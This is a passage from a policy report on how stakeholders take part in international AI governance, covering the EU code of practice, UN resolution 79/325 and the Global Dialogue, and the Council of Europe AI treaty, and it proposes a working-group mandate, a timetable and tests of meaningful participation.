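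The Commission also hired three outside organisations to support the drafting, including Wavestone, a consultancy that had won a Microsoft partner award, and CEPS, a think tank whose corporate members included Google and Meta. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. A public management professor told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. But according to insiders, the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. If a summary leaves out an argument, the chairs may never see it, so a mandate should require support staff to declare their interests too.

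### One disputed risk in four versions

The treatment of discrimination, for example, changed between drafts. The safety chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Every company under that chapter has to assess each risk on the main list.

| Version | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list, with five other risks |
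| Second draft, December 2024 | Probably still on the main list, beside a new list of optional risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Off the main list; discrimination is an example among "other types of risks" that companies may need to consider |
| Final text, July 2025 | Off the main list; companies have to examine whether other risks, including those to fundamental rights, are systemic |

Torchio and Goodger write that the second draft had already moved large-scale discrimination to the optional list of risks, while Corporate Europe Observatory dates that change to the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory's account is more likely, because Google and Microsoft responded to the second draft by asking the drafters, in identical wording, to make that move.

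The chairs themselves explained in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws deal better with some of the risks they had dropped. The AI Act does define systemic risk as specific to such capabilities, and a simple hiring program can discriminate without them.

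The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition also covers harm to fundamental rights and that its preamble mentions discrimination. A joint letter from civil society groups, which CDT (2025) published, added that the drafters were departing from an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio had also chaired.

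The chairs' decision matched the companies' request, which suggests influence but does not prove it, because the chairs had a legal argument they could have reached on their own. The final text partly reversed that decision. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four specified risks and are also expected to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodger welcome this but want a later version to explicitly name discrimination.

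Companies did not win every dispute. The chairs kept outside assessments of the most advanced models despite industry resistance. They removed whistleblower protections from the final text and recommended that the AI Office set up its own reporting channel.

Participants could follow some of these decisions because the chairs added a "summary of changes" after many parts of the third draft. These summaries resemble a response table, but they cite "stakeholder feedback" or "many respondents" without counting or naming anyone. Readers could find the legal reason for moving discrimination, but they learned about the companies' request only from leaked papers. The drafters could have made such requests public by recording who proposed each major change.

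### Working groups before the AI summits

Before co-chairing the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, France and India set up a working group on governance. The group's co-chairs, Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry, report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that it brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months. States held 56% of the 52 places, civil society 19% and companies 13%.

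The group produced a map of the issues that AI governance should cover, including established principles such as transparency and newer concerns such as linguistic diversity. It then compiled a review of existing governance initiatives, based on reports from the organisations running them. The rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify those reports. They shared it instead with the group's members, the organisations concerned and the diplomats working on the Global Digital Compact.

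The rapporteurs were right not to present unchecked claims as findings, but the problem was foreseeable. The mandate could have assigned someone to check a sample, or allowed publication with each entry marked as the organisation's own statement. The co-chairs also concluded that AI needs a system of governance, but admitted that the group had not properly debated the question, so their statement has less authority on this point than the list of 52 members might suggest.

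India organised seven working groups for its February 2026 AI Impact Summit, on subjects including science, skills, access to AI resources, and safe and trusted AI. The groups produced initiatives such as the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks. Governments took note of these in the summit declaration, but using them is voluntary. A platform like the Commons needs someone to maintain it after the summit, so its mandate should name an owner and a source of funding.

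The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada, France and other governments launched in 2020, had standing expert groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The experts wrote reports and ran pilot projects over several years, so unlike a summit group, they had time for research. In 2023, for example, members of the responsible AI group proposed that companies should release a text generator only if they also provide a way to detect its output. EU legislators later required developers to make AI-generated content detectable, though many other people had asked for similar rules.

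The experts' reports were advisory, and member governments did not have to respond to them. The OECD had hosted the Partnership's secretariat since 2020, and in July 2024 the Partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI. Ministers, senior officials and experts still meet in the Partnership's council, most recently in New Delhi in February 2026 (Teo and Bae, 2026, *Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs*).

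### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly authorised working groups for the Scientific Panel but not for the Global Dialogue. The Dialogue's co-chairs therefore cannot create an official UN body with its own budget and a right to submit text. But the resolution does not forbid them from inviting a few people to prepare an informal paper. They already choose the main topics and must take stakeholders' contributions into account. The ambassadors who led the WSIS+20 review set up their sounding board in a similarly informal way.

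An informal group could submit its paper to the consultations on the common understandings as a stakeholder contribution, or a government could submit the paper as its own proposal. Some may object that the co-chairs are creating a body that the Assembly chose not to create. The co-chairs can answer this objection by asking the group for only one product, setting an end date, and stating that membership commits no government. A permanent group would need a new decision, which the Assembly could take at the Compact review in September 2027.

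Questions of evidence could also go to the Scientific Panel, which can set up a group and consult outside experts informally, for example to compare how well different safety tests predict accidents. Because the Panel may not prescribe policy, it could not recommend which test governments should require.

### The independent groups formed after Geneva

Civil society organisations are setting up their own working groups without waiting for an official one. *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) Solicits Applications* (Tewari, 2026) announced three in September 2026, on safe and trusted AI, global AI governance, and infrastructure suited to local needs. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi organise the groups, whose volunteer members come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The groups meet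 online once a month from October 2026 to June 2027.

The groups are meant to deliver concrete policy proposals to the Global Dialogue in May and the Geneva AI Summit in June, but neither has promised to reply. The groups' subjects are also broad. The group on safe and trusted AI could cover safety institutes, evaluations, cybersecurity and incident reporting, each of which would be enough for its own group.

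The calendar is a more urgent problem. To get their proposals to delegations four weeks before the New York meeting, the groups have to finish by 5 April, after six or seven monthly meetings. At 90 minutes each, that is about ten hours of discussion, so the groups will have to do most of the drafting online between meetings. Each group could choose one question by January and leave the rest of its subject for the June summit.

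All six co-leads come from think tanks, research organisations or advocacy groups. This suits the project's aim of including views from Latin America, Africa and Asia, but a sceptical government may dismiss the result as a civil society position. The groups could reduce that risk by naming, with their permission, the government and company members who support each proposal, and by recording who disagreed.

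### The burden on small delegations

Every additional group takes up a small mission's time. Camelli and de Mooij propose a roadmap with six annexes, on subjects such as the evaluation of advanced models, information integrity and AI in public administration. Suppose each annex had its own group, which met for 90 minutes every two weeks and assigned three hours of reading for each meeting. Following all six would take 27 hours a fortnight, about a third of one diplomat's working time. A mission with two or three diplomats for the whole UN agenda could not follow them all, while a large ministry could send a different specialist to each group.

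Camelli and de Mooij recognise the problem and suggest that rapporteurs first write technical notes that map the options, and that governments negotiate the text in a later cycle. Delegations would not have to follow every discussion, but the rapporteurs would gain influence because many governments would first learn about the subject from their notes. Camelli and de Mooij also recommend virtual consultations open to all missions, where delegations could question the rapporteurs.

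The simplest way to protect small missions is to run only one official group before New York. These missions could nominate an expert from a university or regulator at home instead of a diplomat, and several could share one member if that person reports back to all of them. Missions without a member need one short draft and a fixed period for comments. The chairs should never treat a mission's silence as agreement, because its only diplomat who covers AI may have been in another meeting.

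Small civil society organisations need the same protection. In the EU process, many relied on one or two people to follow all four working groups, and deadlines were short, with little notice.

### A specimen mandate

Incident reporting would be a good topic for a first working group, because the government co-chair of the Geneva safety discussion asked for compatible reports before the 2027 meeting. The OECD published a reporting framework with 29 criteria in 2025, so the group could select from existing work. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue could issue the following mandate in December 2026.

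| Item | Text of the mandate |
|---|---|
| Status | Informal group advising the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue. Membership commits no government or organisation. Military AI is excluded. |
| Question | Which facts should every national AI incident report contain, so that authorities in another country can use it? |
| Product | A form of at most two pages, a one-page guide and one completed example. The group uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident. |
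| Recipient | The co-chairs, for the consultations on common understandings. |
| Deadlines | First meeting on 18 January 2027; public draft on 1 March; comments until 15 March; final product on 5 April. |
| Members | Twelve: four government officials, at least two of them from small missions or their capitals; two AI developers; two organisations that use AI systems; two civil society groups; two researchers. The co-chairs choose from a public call. |
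| Chairs | One official and one stakeholder from among the members, from different regions. All members and support staff publish their employers, funders and relevant clients. |
| Drafting | Two other members write the text. They publish each major change with the reason and the name of whoever proposed it. |
| Meetings | Six online meetings of 90 minutes. Minutes appear within five working days. If the chairs meet one kind of participant separately, they offer the others a meeting in the same round and publish minutes of both. |
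| Disagreement | No votes. Any member may attach alternative wording of up to 150 words, with reasons. |
| Reply | By 19 April the co-chairs publish whether they will put the form to governments, in full or in part, and why. |
| End | The group closes on 4 May 2027. |

Companies that develop or use AI could fill at most a third of the seats. That would be enough for them to explain what they can report, and because the group would not vote, they could not block a field they dislike. They could still refuse to supply the information later, as Meta refused to sign the EU code. The guide should therefore separate facts that an authority can collect itself from those that only the developer has.

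Six meetings would take nine hours of each member's time, plus reading. A note-taker and interpretation would cost more than the UN can easily find within existing resources, but a government or foundation could pay for them. If no one pays, the group could work in writing and meet only twice, first to choose the fields and then to settle the final text.

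## Carrying stakeholders' work into the text that governments agree

Governments may leave a working group's product out of the text they agree, even if the group delivers it on time and a plenary praises it. In most forums, outsiders stop participating when delegations move from discussion to negotiation. In the Global Dialogue, that point lies between the co-chairs' summaries, which stakeholders and governments influence on similar terms, and the common understandings, which only governments can approve.

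### A summary and a negotiated text

| | Co-chairs' summary | Common understandings |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Two ambassadors | Governments, probably from a draft by the co-chairs |
| Who has to accept it | Nobody else | Governments |
| How a stakeholder gets a sentence in | Persuade the co-chairs | Persuade the co-chairs or a government, then hope nobody objects |
| How a government gets a sentence out | It can only complain | It can refuse to agree |
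| What others can do with it later | Cite what the co-chairs heard | Hold governments to what they accepted |

An idea is easier to get into a co-chairs' summary than into a text that governments agree, but it carries less weight there. The September 2026 co-chairs' summary lists human rights as one of four areas of emerging convergence. Yet the Group of 77 and China left human rights out of their joint statement, as did a group of countries formed to cooperate on AI capacity-building. EJIL: Talk! concludes that a rights-based approach divides countries.

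The co-chairs can defend their reading. Their wording is close to a phrase in paragraph 4 of the Dialogue's founding resolution, which every member state accepted in 2025, and leaving a subject out of a five-minute speech is not the same as opposing it. Uruguay delivered the Group of 77's statement but based its own on human rights law, so we can't infer each member's view from a group's silence. But the co-chairs did not need anyone's agreement to their sentence. In a negotiation, one government might ask for "applicable" human rights law, another might want the right to development mentioned first, and the sentence would stay in the text only if all of them could accept the result. Child protection has the best chance of staying in, because it stood out among the summary's recurring themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

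Stakeholders can still use the summary, because governments have to take it into account in 2027. Organisations that ask to see drafts can cite its fourth area of convergence, which includes a call for more multistakeholder engagement.

### How stakeholders' role changed in the drafts of resolution 79/325

The diplomats who led the negotiations on the resolution first proposed a more open design, with "connected intergovernmental and multistakeholder tracks", in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The paper followed two consultations with member states and one with stakeholders. The later versions were successive revisions of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*.

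| Version | What governments would produce | Stakeholders' role in it |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, February 2025 | Non-binding outputs | A track connected to the governments' track |
| Second revision | A chapter on AI governance in the Compact review | Indirect, because the chapter would reflect the summaries "and the discussions" |
| Third revision, June 2025 | A separate resolution on AI governance | None stated; only the summaries count |
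| Fourth revision | A negotiated declaration | They may endorse it |
| Adopted text, August 2025 | Common understandings | They may contribute material |

The third revision of the United Nations draft resolution was the weakest version for carrying stakeholders' work into the agreed text. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the plan for a separate resolution was new. Governments would have negotiated that resolution using the co-chairs' summaries, so a stakeholder's argument would have counted only if the co-chairs had included it.

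In the United Nations' fourth revision, the declaration was "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders". Endorsement comes after the wording is final, so it gives most organisations no influence over the text. Governments ask beforehand what an organisation would sign only if they badly want its signature. Large AI developers would therefore have gained most from endorsement, as they did in the EU's code of practice. The adopted text replaced endorsement with contributions, which gives a small university the same formal standing as a large company but also means that no company has to say publicly whether it supports the result.

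Negotiators also changed who runs the process. In the fourth revision, the diplomats in charge of the Compact review were to lead "intergovernmental negotiations". In the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue hold "consultations", so the people who listen to stakeholders in New York will also guide the governments' talks. The co-chairs have more freedom over procedure in consultations than they would in negotiations, but they don't have to admit stakeholders.

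Other changes favoured openness. The second revision encouraged candidates for the Scientific Panel to disclose conflicts of interest. The third required them to do so and made voluntary contributions public. The third revision also capped the number of Panel members of the same nationality, the fourth added a cap on members with the same affiliation, and the final text has both caps. The drafts do not record who asked for these changes, so they cannot show whether stakeholders' lobbying helped.

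### How the Council of Europe closed its drafting group

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote a binding treaty on AI in two stages. From 2019 to 2021, a preparatory committee worked out what the treaty might contain. Civil society observers took part in all its meetings for two years, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence then negotiated the text. Non-member countries such as the United States, Canada and Israel also took part, and NGOs and companies attended as observers.

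At its meeting in September 2022, the committee set up a drafting group limited to potential parties to the treaty, meaning eligible states and the EU. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023) records this as a decision, but ICC, a business association that attended the next meeting, disputes that. Its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the United States proposed the arrangement with support from Canada and the UK, and that the committee never formally approved it. The Council of Europe's list of decisions (2022), dated the last day of the September meeting, already includes the drafting group and its composition. The secretariat therefore did not add the decision months later, although the list doesn't show whether every delegation understood what it had agreed to.

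Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), protested in a letter to the chair, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, and asked to join the drafting group or at least to watch it work. When the committee discussed the letter in January 2023, four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023). ICC reports that the UK and the EU then suggested keeping the group closed, and the other countries agreed.

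Schneider's first reason was that the committee had already made its decision and only voting members could reopen it. He added that outsiders had helped shape the preparatory work, which the first draft drew on, and that the Council's tradition of involving them did not mean every step was open to everyone. He also promised a plenary before and after each drafting session. Observers could propose text at the first plenary, would receive the new draft and the reasons for the changes within days, and could comment again at the second.

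Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quotes a different reason from the news site Euractiv, which reported that the United States wanted "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Both explanations could be true, since a chair can defend a rule on principle when a powerful delegation wants it for its own purposes.

On paper, observers had more rights than ECOSOC gives NGOs, because they could see drafts and propose wording. But the drafting group was closed to civil society and to companies, including Meta and Microsoft, which attended the January plenary. Critics objected most to the access given to governments from outside the Council. CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI* complains that these governments sat in the drafting group while civil society did not, and that these governments seemed to play a decisive role from the start.

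The promised alternation became harder to keep in mid-2023. In June the committee asked for informal drafting meetings on unresolved issues, to run until December. Nearly five months passed between the end of one plenary on 2 June and the end of the next on 26 October (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Observers could comment on the results of any informal meetings held in that gap, but they could not comment before each meeting.

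### What happened to the rules on private companies

The main dispute was whether the treaty should require countries to regulate companies as strictly as public authorities. The first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), covered both, but some of its requirements and bans applied only to the public sector.

| Version | Private companies |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, June 2022 | Covered alongside public authorities, which have some extra duties |
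| Revised zero draft, January 2023 | Still covered, but a separate chapter deals with essential goods and services such as health, housing and finance |
| Working draft, July 2023 | Covers any AI system that could interfere with human rights; no longer mentions public or private actors |
| Draft of December 2023 | Three options, one of which applies the treaty to public authorities and asks for "appropriate steps" on companies |
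| Final text, 2024 | Applies to public authorities and companies acting for them; countries must "address risks and impacts" from other companies |

Under the final text, each country decides which obligations to impose on the private sector, as *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* explains. Each must declare whether it will apply the treaty's main obligations to companies or use other measures. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always wanted private actors in the treaty's scope.

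Stoyanova concludes that the level of protection fell during the negotiations, partly because the treaty regulates companies only indirectly. She also argues that its abstract wording does not necessarily weaken the obligations, since countries have to read them together with human rights law.

### How much of the result came from the closure

The order of events makes it less likely that the closure was the main cause. Governments had sent written comments on the zero draft by early September 2022, before the drafting group existed. Statewatch, which published the comments, reports that a number of delegations wanted the treaty to cover the private sector but that the UK did not ask for this. At the September meeting, some delegations argued that the treaty should focus mainly on the public sector.

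The first change to the treaty's structure also came early, in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023). Schneider and the secretariat wrote it after observers and governments had commented, but before closed drafting of the main articles began. The draft still covered companies, but its separate chapters made it easier to set different duties for them later.

Bargaining between states is a better explanation. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) described an American-led push to exclude private companies from the treaty. The United States could refuse to sign, and a treaty meant to be global needed the country where most leading AI developers are based. The United States did sign the final text. Observers in the drafting room would have had no vote and no comparable bargaining power.

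Observers also knew that the issue was open. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) shows that civil society groups were still asking for a broad scope in July 2023. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention* (2023) included all three options in December, three months before the committee finished. Campaigners had time to respond but could not see which governments supported which option.

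The lack of information about governments' positions is the strongest evidence that closing the drafting sessions mattered. Stoyanova found that the public records of the plenaries do not reveal individual states' positions, and the drafting sessions were confidential. If a minister praised strong AI rules at home, a campaign group there could not check what the country's diplomats had asked for in Strasbourg. The phrase covering "public or private actors" also disappeared between January and July 2023, when drafting was closed. In the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft* (2023), the new article was a proposal from the chair that the committee had not yet discussed, so it is unclear whether a government had requested the change.

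The closure therefore probably had little to do with why companies got separate treatment. It may have made that treatment easier for governments to accept, since few of them had to defend the choice in public. Nobody can measure this effect, because there was no open negotiation on the same treaty for comparison.

### When secrecy helps

Governments have a good reason to bargain in private. Suppose a government would lose 3 points of public support by accepting common rules on AI incident reports, but would get computing power worth 5 points in return. The deal leaves it 2 points ahead. But if a newspaper reports the offer before the other side has replied, and the government loses another 4 points to the criticism, it ends up 2 points behind even if it gets the deal. If it expects this, it will not make the offer, and both sides lose an agreement they wanted.

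This argument justifies keeping offers confidential, but not hiding the draft. Outsiders reading a text with three unattributed options can see what is in dispute but not who might give way. The Council of Europe published such a text in December 2023 and still reached agreement the following March.

Speed is a weaker argument for closed drafting. At a meeting in January 2023, the Council's officials expected negotiations to end that September, and the chair mentioned 15 November. The committee finished in March 2024, partly because the EU was completing its own AI Act at the time. Small groups draft faster than large ones, but a meeting of 193 governments is large even when it is closed. The case shows that closed drafting does not guarantee a quick result, though it does not show that an open group would have been faster.

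Confidential drafts also tend to leak, but only to some people. A company that briefs 30 missions will probably see a draft of the common understandings within days, while a community group in Malawi will not. Statewatch obtained the Council's zero draft although the cover was marked "restricted". Global Partners Digital, an official observer, stated in its *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) that it had used only public documents. Observers who respect confidentiality can have less material to use in public than people who receive leaks.

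If every draft is public, some delegations will insert wording they expect to lose, to show voters or allies that they tried, and campaigns can then make that wording harder to withdraw. But a published draft lets an engineer point out that a reporting duty is unworkable before governments adopt it, and lets citizens ask their own ministry what it wants. Publishing drafts helps most early on, when delegations can still change their instructions, while privacy helps most at the end, when they trade one paragraph for another.

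### Routes into the 2027 common understandings

Publishing drafts is the most useful step, because every other form of participation depends on knowing the text. The co-chairs could publish them without a new mandate, although governments might object. Each version should show the changes and give a reason for the important ones. Schneider promised this to observers in Strasbourg, and the co-chairs could offer it to everyone.

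A hearing before each reading (the governments' paragraph-by-paragraph discussion of the draft) would let stakeholders speak while their comments can still affect the outcome. The hearing should cover only the points still in dispute, and the diplomats who will negotiate them need to attend. Holding it a week before the reading, rather than the day before, would give them time to consult their capitals.

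Governments can already propose any wording, including wording from a university or a trade union, but this favours organisations that know diplomats. An ECOSOC-style rule, with short amendments that need only one sponsor, would help others too if the co-chairs published every proposal. A human rights group with no hope of support from its own government could then find a sponsor in another region, and a small mission could find useful text without writing it.

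Admitting observers to the drafting room is harder because the resolution calls the consultations "intergovernmental", so in practice governments would have to consent. Even if they did, delegations would probably move the most sensitive bargaining outside the room, and observers would hear official positions repeated. Hearing those positions once would still be useful, so a dozen silent observers, chosen by their own constituencies, could attend the first reading and report the arguments without attributing them to countries. They would gain little from attending the last night of talks.

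In April, the co-chairs would tell a working group only whether its product will reach governments. They should reply again after the negotiation and state whether governments accepted the product, changed it or left it out. If governments cannot agree on a joint explanation, the co-chairs can still list the main objections without naming anyone.

The Scientific Panel has no formal way to feed its work into the common understandings. Under the elements paper of February 2025, the Dialogue could suggest topics for the Panel to assess, but the later revisions omit this. The Panel can still publish thematic briefs and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Center on International Cooperation recommends that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide the consultations.

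They could ask the Panel for a short brief on each candidate priority area, then invite it to check the facts in every draft. If governments wrote that safety tests reliably predict accidents, for example, the Panel could reply that the evidence does not support this. It would not comment on whether testing should be a priority, because its mandate excludes policy advice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a similar safeguard. Governments approve its summaries line by line, but the scientists check that the wording stays consistent with their report.

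### A timetable for open and closed stages

The time available depends on the date of the Compact review, which will take place during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation puts the review in September, while CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* puts it between October 2027 and August 2028. The co-chairs should plan for September. They can use the New York meeting in May to discuss a draft, since they do not have to finish there.

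| Date in 2027 | Step | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April | First draft, with a response table and the Panel's notes on facts | Everyone can read it |
| 3–4 May | Hearing on disputed points at the New York meeting | Governments and stakeholders |
| 17 May | Second draft and a short summary of the New York meeting | Everyone can read them |
| 24 May | Deadline for amendments with a government sponsor | Governments and stakeholders |
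| 1–3 June | First reading | Governments speak; observers watch if governments agree |
| 7 June | Third draft, with unattributed options and reasons for changes | Everyone can read it |
| 14 June | Two-hour online hearing on the remaining options | Governments and stakeholders |
| 21–25 June | Final reading | Governments only |
| 2 July | Agreed text, replies to working groups and sponsored amendments | Everyone can read them |

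The first draft would reach delegations four weeks before New York, giving small missions time to get instructions. The short summary on 17 May matters because a full one might not be ready until July, too late for negotiators to use. Only the final reading would be completely closed. By then stakeholders would have seen three drafts, and governments could exchange concessions for a week without explaining each offer.

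After 2 July, governments should be free to publish statements explaining what they accepted and why, as they often do when the General Assembly adopts a resolution. Citizens would learn their government's position once the bargaining was over, whereas they could not learn it from the public records in Strasbourg.

If some governments refuse to admit observers to the first reading, the co-chairs should concede that before they concede the published drafts, since an organisation can do more with the text than by observing the reading. If governments can't agree on a priority area by the end of June, the co-chairs should publish the remaining options and pass them to the Compact review. Dropping the subject instead would give every government that opposed it a reason to stall.

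## Judging whether participation was meaningful

"Meaningful participation" covers several things that can happen separately. For example, a youth group may be admitted and given a speaking slot but never receive a reply, while a company that doesn't attend may still get its wording into the text through a minister. Five narrower tests make it easier to tell which parts of a process worked.

### Five tests

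| Test | Evidence that would settle it | How an organiser could pass on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Access: who could take part? | Counts of people who applied, gained approval, got a visa and came, by country and type of organisation | Announce total registrations and count each branch of a company separately |
| Hearing: who could put their case to the people who decide? | Timed transcripts and a list of the decision-makers in the room | Schedule stakeholders after the ministers have left |
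| Answer: who got a reply with reasons? | A response table | Write "noted" beside every proposal |
| Text: what changed because of a proposal? | Dated drafts, proposals and government positions | Credit stakeholders with wording that was already there |
| Follow-up: what happened afterwards? | A report on who did what, by when and with what money | Launch an initiative that has no owner or budget |

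Someone who expects punishment at home for criticising their government may attend the meeting and say nothing, so attendance figures can overstate how many people were able to participate. The organisations that wrote to the co-chairs through Derechos Digitales in April 2026 asked for measures to prevent reprisals and to help anyone who suffers them. An evaluator could ask participants confidentially whether they held back.

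If the test is whether participants changed the text, organisers can also pass it with trivial edits. When they add the word "inclusive" to a sentence at a charity's request, nobody has to do anything differently. An evaluator should record whether a change affects what a government or company is expected to do.

### Different standards for different roles

People in a consultative role should get access, a hearing and an answer. Organisers promised to listen to them, and governments may have good reasons to refuse what they ask. If a university proposes a reporting rule and governments reject it, the consultation has still worked as long as the university learns why. Judging consultations by changes to the text would tempt organisers to adopt the easiest proposals and avoid the important ones.

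A substantive role has to pass all five tests, because it is defined by the ability to change the outcome. If a stakeholder co-chairs a drafting group through ten versions and their view never affects a sentence, the role is not substantive. This standard applies to the role and not to each person who holds it, since a member who argues for a clause and loses has still taken part. A veto can also shape the text without being used, because drafters leave out what they expect its holder to block. Organisers should keep abandoned drafts because they contain the evidence of this.

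Participants who help write a text also share responsibility for carrying it out. If a company agrees to a passage on sharing incident reports, the follow-up test includes whether the company shares them.

Participants need to know in advance which standard applies to them. After Geneva, five civil society coalitions asked the organisers to explain the roles of the co-chairs and thematic co-facilitators more clearly, to "set the correct expectations", according to the Global Network Initiative.

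### The São Paulo guidelines

The best-known standard comes from NETmundial+10 (2024), a two-day meeting on internet governance in São Paulo with more than 700 participants from governments, companies, universities, technical bodies and civil society. Its non-binding statement contains the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which consist of 13 guidelines and 12 process steps. They are partly meant to help people assess processes that are multistakeholder in name only. The April letter asked the Global Dialogue's co-chairs to apply the guidelines, and a Swiss foreign ministry official cited them on 8 July when describing plans for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

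The guidelines cover access in most detail. They recommend that organisers take account of differences in power, give participants information and resources, and respect their languages. For hearing, they recommend informed discussion in which stakeholders take part on an equal footing. The five tests do not require equal footing, because a forum can give a trade union a fair hearing and still leave the decision to governments.

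Another part of the statement, on improving processes that governments run, covers answers and changes to the text. It calls for documenting how contributions were "made, evaluated and incorporated", along with dissenting views. A response table and marked-up drafts would satisfy this. For follow-up, the last two process steps in NETmundial+10's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* call for organisers to hold stakeholders accountable for their commitments, monitor progress, and adapt the process in response to feedback.

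The guidelines are broader than the five tests because they also cover human rights, ways to resolve conflicts, long-term effects and coordination with other forums. A meeting could pass all five tests and still produce an agreed text that harms people's rights, so the tests cannot replace the guidelines as a standard for good governance.

But the guidelines are hard to use for measuring participation, because an organiser who holds one webinar and another who spends six months in regional meetings can both claim to have engaged stakeholders. Participants in São Paulo recognised the problem and left the Internet Governance Forum to develop metrics. The five tests provide some of these metrics by matching each claim with a document or count.

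### What NGOs gain from access

Researchers mostly study influence by asking the people involved or by comparing what those people requested with the final text.

Jonas Tallberg, Lisa Dellmuth, Hans Agné and Andreas Duit used the first method in *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2018). They surveyed more than 400 NGOs active in five international organisations and interviewed officials. Their evidence supported the idea that NGOs gain influence by giving officials useful information in exchange for access. They compared this explanation with three others: money, international networks and campaigns to mobilise public opinion.

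The finding suggests that an NGO with a good study of how AI affects hospitals may gain more from a meeting than one with a large delegation. But it relies on NGOs' own assessments of their influence, and an NGO has reasons to tell its donors, and itself, that its work is effective. Officials may also give access to groups they already agree with, in which case access and apparent influence would be correlated even if the access changed nothing.

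Evaluators can compare submissions with final texts instead of relying on participants' opinions of their own success. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to move their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. This effect was stronger when businesses sent a larger share of the comments. The law required these agencies to answer significant comments, so requiring replies does not guarantee equal influence.

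Heike Klüver examined 56 European policy issues and 2,696 interest groups in *The Contextual Nature of Lobbying* (2011). She used software that places texts on a scale by how often they use particular words, and checked whether the European Commission's position had moved towards each group's. A group's success depended partly on the size of the coalition on its side, so studying one organisation in isolation can be misleading. Counting words lets researchers cover thousands of documents, but it can miss small differences in wording that have large effects, such as the difference between "companies must publish test results" and "companies need not publish test results".

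*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), by Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, examined 70 EU legislative proposals and found that business was often less successful than citizen groups. This was largely because many of the proposals would have tightened rules that companies wanted to keep. How successful a group appears therefore depends on where researchers start measuring. If they examine only the last stage, a company that removes nine costly clauses before the proposal is published but fails to remove the tenth will appear to have failed.

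None of these studies measured the Global Dialogue, and an agency that writes binding rules differs from two ambassadors who write a summary. The studies still suggest what to record in New York: the evidence each group supplied, who supported the same proposal, and the first and last drafts.

### When a government already held the same view

A match between a request and the final text does not show that the request had any effect. If an NGO asks for a child protection clause that a government was already planning to propose, the clause might have appeared even if the NGO had stayed away. To establish influence, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the NGO, which nobody can observe.

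Suppose stakeholders make 100 proposals for a text and 40 of them end up in it. An organiser could report a success rate of 40%. A researcher who knows what governments had already proposed can divide the results further:

| | A stakeholder also proposed it | No stakeholder proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A government had already proposed it | 35 of 50 adopted (70%) | 39 of 60 adopted (65%) |
| No government had proposed it | 5 of 50 adopted (10%) | Not applicable |

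Governments adopted 65% of their own proposals that had no stakeholder support. Stakeholder support raised that rate by only five percentage points, or two or three proposals out of 50. Stakeholders may therefore have caused seven or eight of the 40 successes, including the five proposals that no government had made.

This estimate can be wrong in either direction. A government may have got its idea from an NGO at home a year earlier, in which case the table would understate the NGO's influence. Or stakeholders may have supported ideas that were already likely to succeed, in which case even the five extra points would overstate their influence. Researchers can reduce the first problem by tracing an idea through emails, meeting notes and earlier drafts, and by asking officials when they first heard it. That takes weeks for each proposal, so it suits a few disputed sentences better than an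 entire text.

A lottery would provide stronger evidence. If 100 proposals of similar quality compete for 50 places at a hearing, the co-chairs could draw the places at random and later compare how many proposals governments adopted from each group. The draw would make it unlikely that one group had much more government support from the start. But suppose governments adopted 15 of the 50 proposals they heard and 10 of the 50 they didn't. That gap of ten percentage points would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take nearly 300 proposals in each group. The organisers would have to combine several years of results, and the forum may not last that long.

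### Why acceptance is different from influence

Some governments value participation because it may make the public more willing to accept an agreement. Researchers test this effect with survey experiments, in which they randomly give people different descriptions of a decision and compare their reactions.

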